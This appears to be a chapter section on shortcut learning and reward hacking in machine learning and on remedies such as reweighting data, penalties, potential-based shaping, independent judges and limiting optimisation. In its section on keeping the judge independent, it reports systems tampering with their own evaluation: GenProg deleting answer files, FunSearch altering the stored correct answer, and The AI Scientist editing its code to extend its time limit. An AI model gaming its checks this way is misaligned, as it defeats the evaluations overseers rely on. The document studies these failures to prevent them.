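With a fixed dataset, a designer can give more weight to the examples that contradict a shortcut. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an image classifier that had learned to rely on a small patch. Adding the patch to pictures of things other than automobiles changed the classifier's answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a paired clean network. Further training with 50 relevant counterexamples reduced that rate to about 10.1% and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%.

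Some of this improvement could have come from extra training of any kind, so the experiment included a matched set of examples without the patch. The counterexamples reduced the patch's effect by 14.6 percentage points more than the matched set, which brought it down only to about 25%. The counterexamples did better in all five runs, but the network still relied on the patch far more than the clean network did.

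Retraining only the last layer of a network takes less computation, and it can work because the network often still has the features it needs for the intended solution. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that this raised accuracy on waterbirds with land backgrounds from 72.86% to 92.55%. In pictures of skin lesions, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch on the skin rose from 64.38% to 85.84%. However, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell significantly, and overall accuracy fell slightly. According to the paper, the network may not have stopped using the unwanted features.

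The benefit of retraining the last layer seems to come from using better-balanced data. Earlier work had found that retraining helped even when the new data contained as few counterexamples as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the ratio of rare to common groups in the new data from 0.05 to 1, with the amount of data held constant. Retraining helped substantially only when the new data was better balanced than the original data. On Waterbirds and a set of online comments, accuracy on the group where the network did worst closely tracked that of networks trained from the start with the same balance.

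Retraining is still useful because a designer only has to balance a small dataset. One method does this without knowing which examples are rare. It gives each example a weight proportional to

e^(−γp),

where p is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct answer and γ controls how strongly the weights differ. If γ is 4, an example with p = 0.10 gets about 30 times the weight of one with p = 0.95, apart from an adjustment for the size of each class. A network that relies on backgrounds will tend to get waterbirds on land wrong, so those pictures gain influence. Mislabelled pictures would gain influence too, since the network also assigns their labels a low probability.

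Tsoy and Konstantinov found in their experiments that most of the encoding of shortcut features happened in early layers, while most of the forgetting of useful features happened in later ones. This pattern varied so much between datasets and architectures that they recommend tailoring any layer-by-layer remedy to both.

### Penalising the shortcut

More varied training conditions may not help if the shortcut still earns as much reward as the intended behaviour and takes less effort. The cleaning robot in Osei's simulation could raise its dirt-sensor reading by covering dirt with a rug, which was much easier than carrying it to a bin. Osei added a penalty of 2 each time the robot covered dirt, and another penalty if it was still carrying dirt when time ran out. Clearing a cell raised the reading by 1, so covering dirt now produced a net loss of 1, while delivering it still produced a gain.

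| Result at the end of training | Sensor reward only | With penalties and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Units of dirt delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

The penalties in this simulation count exactly what the sensor misses. When dirt disappears from the sensor's view, the robot has delivered it, covered it or is still carrying it. Therefore

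rise in sensor reading = deliveries + penalised events.

If the program ended an episode before the number of penalised events could exceed K, the number of deliveries would always be at least the rise in the sensor reading minus K. Osei did not test this hard limit, and the robot in the experiment could still incur a penalty when the expected reward outweighed it.

The published figures contain two discrepancies. Osei describes the improved robot as free of both covering and abandonment, but its sensor reading rose by 3 and it made only two deliveries, so it must have ended the episode with dirt on board. The first robot's published rise is 2, but the grid starts with 20 clean cells and the robot's final reading was 23, which is a rise of 3. Neither changes the main result.

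The penalty's separate effect is harder to estimate, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest delivery, which the robot was unlikely to discover by chance. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote these demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot. The improvement therefore seems to need both the penalty and the demonstrations. Osei tested the combination on only one layout.

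A designer can also remove an unwanted action. After physicists objected that the fusion controller strained their machine, the researchers retrained it without access to the coils involved. Dharna and colleagues report that the retrained controller kept the plasma stable without the strain. But this fix depended on physicists recognising the danger, just as Osei's penalty depended on knowing how the robot could fool the sensor.

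### Why potential-based shaping is safe

Some shortcuts come from rewards that a designer adds to guide the learner, such as the targets in CoastRunners. Potential-based shaping can provide guidance without creating a new shortcut. The designer assigns each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. For a step from s to s′, the learner receives the extra reward

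F = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count.

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps, multiplying each by γ once for every step that came before it:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The term γφ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every other term except the first potential and the last, which leaves

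γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

If the last potential is 0, or the episode lasts so long that γᵀ is practically 0, the total discounted shaping reward is −φ(s₀). This depends only on where the learner starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

Suppose γ is 1 and a boat sails in a circle, its distance from the goal going from 3 to 2 to 1 and back to 3. Its extra rewards are 1, 1 and −2, which add up to 0. If the designer rewarded only movement towards the goal, the boat would gain 2 on every lap and could keep circling for reward forever.

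Shaping cannot repair a flawed reward, because the same guarantee also preserves a best policy that the designer doesn't want. Osei used shaping to guide both robots towards dirt, and the robot without penalties still covered the dirt. The guarantee was only approximate in that experiment. Episodes ended after 40 steps with γ at 0.95, so about 13% of the last potential remained in the total reward and could differ between policies.

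### Keeping the judge independent

If a learner can influence how it is scored, doing so may be easier than solving the task. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and selects them by the number of tests they pass. In one experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and the other candidates then got perfect scores. In another experiment, GenProg was meant to repair a sorting program but evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted.

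A designer could prevent the program under test from deleting the answer files by running the judge separately, so that the program has no access to them. The empty list would still pass, because the test was incomplete.

Systems based on language models have interfered with their evaluation in similar ways. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions by rewriting programs, found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. The AI Scientist, which runs machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit on each run. When an experiment took too long, the system edited its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna and colleagues also describe a robot claw whose human judge was independent of the learner but could see it only through a camera. The claw learned to position itself between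 the camera and the object so that it appeared to be handling the object.

Judging a model's answers against an independent source can improve its accuracy. In the 20-step training runs described earlier, a language model ended up about seven percentage points more accurate in mathematics when its reward was based on true answers instead of its own majority votes.

Designers can also restrict what a judge sees. The programming-puzzle system, for example, hid the generator's own descriptions from its judge. Held-out tests are another option, but they lose their value if designers select on them repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 programs guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. They average 50 correct answers, but the best will probably get about 66. A designer who keeps that program has selected for luck, even though none of the programs saw the questions in advance. A held-out test from the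 same source as the training data also shares that data's coincidences.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

When a score only roughly matches the designer's aims, improving it moderately may serve those aims better than improving it as far as possible. The OpenAI language model that steered every story to a wedding had gone well past this point. Paul Christiano, who led the team, thought the model that scored positive feeling was a weak predictor and was more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring ending however a story began.

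A common safeguard is to penalise the learner for moving away from a reference policy, usually its own behaviour before training. With one standard penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(score/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose 1% of a model's stories originally end in a wedding, and those stories score 2 points more than the others. If β is 1, the share of weddings rises to about 7%. If β is 0.25, it rises to about 97%. The scoring model is equally flawed in both cases, but the stronger penalty limits the damage.

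The penalty also limits real improvements, since it cannot distinguish a better story from a wedding scene that merely scores well. It may also only delay the problem. Changing its strength did not prevent the eventual decline of the small language model that trained on its own majority votes. Stopping earlier would have preserved the gains, but the designer would have needed some true answers to know when to stop. Changing the size of updates may likewise only change when a model begins to exploit its reward.

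Early stopping can preserve a shortcut that more training would have corrected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training the mouse for much longer made it slightly less likely to pursue the dish instead of the cheese. Limiting optimisation therefore makes sense when the shortcut scores higher than the intended solution, but the learner may need more optimisation when it scores lower.

### Looking at behaviour as well as scores

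A score can improve greatly without any improvement in the intended skill. Lehman and colleagues describe Krcah's attempt to evolve simulated creatures that jump. The first score measured the greatest height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that did not move. Krcah then measured how far the creature's lowest block rose above the ground, and some scores increased almost tenfold. The reason was unclear until Krcah watched the creatures, which had heavy heads on long poles and kicked the foot of the pole into the air as they fell over.

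It also helps to compare a learner with one known to ignore the goal. In *CoinRun*, for example, a baseline agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the moved coin almost as often as the trained agent.

The same behaviour can have several explanations. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level could have learned to move right or to approach the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to separate the two explanations, and the results suggested that the agent had learned to move right.

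The most direct way to test whether a system uses a feature is to change the feature and see whether the answer changes. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, but none of the carton pictures in the standard test set did. When they added a similar watermark to every test picture, the overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

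That test requires someone to suspect the watermark first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes *counterfactual explainers*, which search for a small but meaningful change to a picture that changes the classifier's answer. If the explainer turns a waterbird into a landbird by changing the shape of its beak, the classifier may be using a sensible feature, but if it changes only the background, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut. The altered picture has to remain realistic because networks behave unpredictably on unnatural inputs, so an unrealistic change might reveal nothing about how they classify ordinary pictures.

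### Why patching one exploit at a time is weak

Designers who find an exploit usually want to block it and carry on. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. An evolutionary algorithm, which scored each arrangement with the physicists' energy model, found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next search found very low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

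Suppose the best legitimate solution to a problem scores 10, and three exploits score 30, 25 and 15. If the designer blocks the first exploit, the second becomes the highest-scoring solution, and the designer has to block all three before the legitimate solution scores highest. Nobody knows in advance how many exploits there are. A critique agent can check for familiar exploits before a search begins, but it may miss new ones.

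Blocking one shortcut can also strengthen another. Li and colleagues tested a network trained on pictures with altered textures, a known remedy for relying too much on texture. Adding the watermark raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 percentage points, compared with 40 for the ordinary network. But its overall accuracy fell by 17.3 points, less than the ordinary network's 26.7, so only the carton result suggests that it relied more on the watermark. It also started from a much lower accuracy (60.1%), which makes the two networks harder to compare.

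In a more controlled dataset, Li and colleagues pasted cars onto urban or rural backgrounds and put another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each one. The background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time, and both were misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures. Examples that contradict every shortcut at once therefore quickly become scarce as the number of shortcuts grows. Several existing remedies made models rely less on one cue but more on the other. The researchers' own method addresses several shortcuts together, but the designer has to know what kinds to expect.

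Patching sometimes succeeds. GenProg eventually produced working repairs after its users improved the tests and banned certain behaviours, and creatures that had exploited errors in a physics simulator later evolved realistic ways of moving. It is safer to remove the difference that makes a whole class of exploits possible, as Ofria's last remedy did by measuring digital organisms under the same conditions in which they competed.

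### What constraints can cost

Any restriction on a search may also exclude solutions its designer would have welcomed. In March 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn was using a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. The program combined virtual lasers, crystals and other equipment, calculated the result, and kept useful combinations as building blocks for later designs.

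The dimension of an entangled state is the number of linked possibilities it contains. If two photons are always both red, both green or both blue, for example, their entanglement has three dimensions. Krenn gave the program two crystals that could each produce a pair of photons with three-dimensional entanglement. He assumed the whole system could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but a week later the program had found a state with 10.

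The extra dimension came from the source of the photons. The program had arranged their paths so that either crystal could have produced all of them, and quantum mechanics left both possibilities open. It had rediscovered a technique from an experiment by Leonard Mandel in the early 1990s, which Krenn had not known about and nobody had applied to this kind of entanglement. The result led Krenn's group to a connection between quantum experiments and graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Other groups have since confirmed some of its predictions in the laboratory.

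If Krenn had programmed the supposed limit of nine into the search, it would have discarded this result as an error. The simulator instead constrained the search with the known behaviour of real equipment, which made the surprising state believable. The carbon search had too few constraints because its model left out physical laws that it needed. Constraints that describe how the world works are therefore less likely to exclude a valuable discovery than constraints that describe what the designer expects to find.

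Some constraints make discoveries easier. Researchers used FunSearch to look for large sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. They noticed a symmetry in some of its best programs and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry. FunSearch soon found much larger sets, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound for the problem.

### Telling a discovery from a shortcut

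A useful test for shortcuts is whether a solution still works when accidental conditions change. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light, and many spun towards it instead of steering smoothly. By this test, spinning was a discovery rather than a shortcut, even though it looks like a poor solution. It still worked at high speeds, where the standard design could not adjust quickly enough. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

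After 5,000 generations, Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit could distinguish perfectly between two electrical signals of different frequencies, but it worked only at the temperatures in his laboratory and relied on the quirks of one particular chip. Its performance got worse when Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit.

In other cases, whether a solution is a shortcut depends on which conditions count as accidental. Babak Hodjat evolved a program to select and forward signals that seemed to have too few rules for the job but gave the right output for every possible input. The program relied on the order in which the software evaluated its rules, so it might fail in software that used a different order. It is compact and correct for someone who never intends to change the software, but may be a shortcut if the rules are to be used elsewhere.

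The test also has to measure everything the designer cares about. The fusion controller's first strategy might have kept the plasma stable under many conditions while still damaging the machine. Testing under different conditions would not have exposed the problem unless someone had also measured the mechanical strain.

### Choosing remedies by degree of specification

The available remedies depend on how much the designer has specified. When there are labelled answers, the designer can look for examples that contradict a shortcut. If survival is the only criterion, there is no reward to correct, so the designer has to change the environment or test what survives. A learner that generates its own training signal often needs specific safeguards, such as a variance term to prevent collapse, or a small training set if the model learns from its own votes.

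| What the designer specifies | Remedies to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer for each example | Balance the data, add counterexamples, change suspected features in tests | Counterexamples become scarce when there are several shortcuts |
| A score | Vary the environment, penalise known exploits, separate the judge from the learner | Unknown exploits remain |
| A local rule or self-generated signal | Block trivial solutions, limit training, check results externally | The system's own signal may not show when it fails |
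| Survival or replication | Change the environment, test survivors under new conditions | The designer may not have decided what would count as success |
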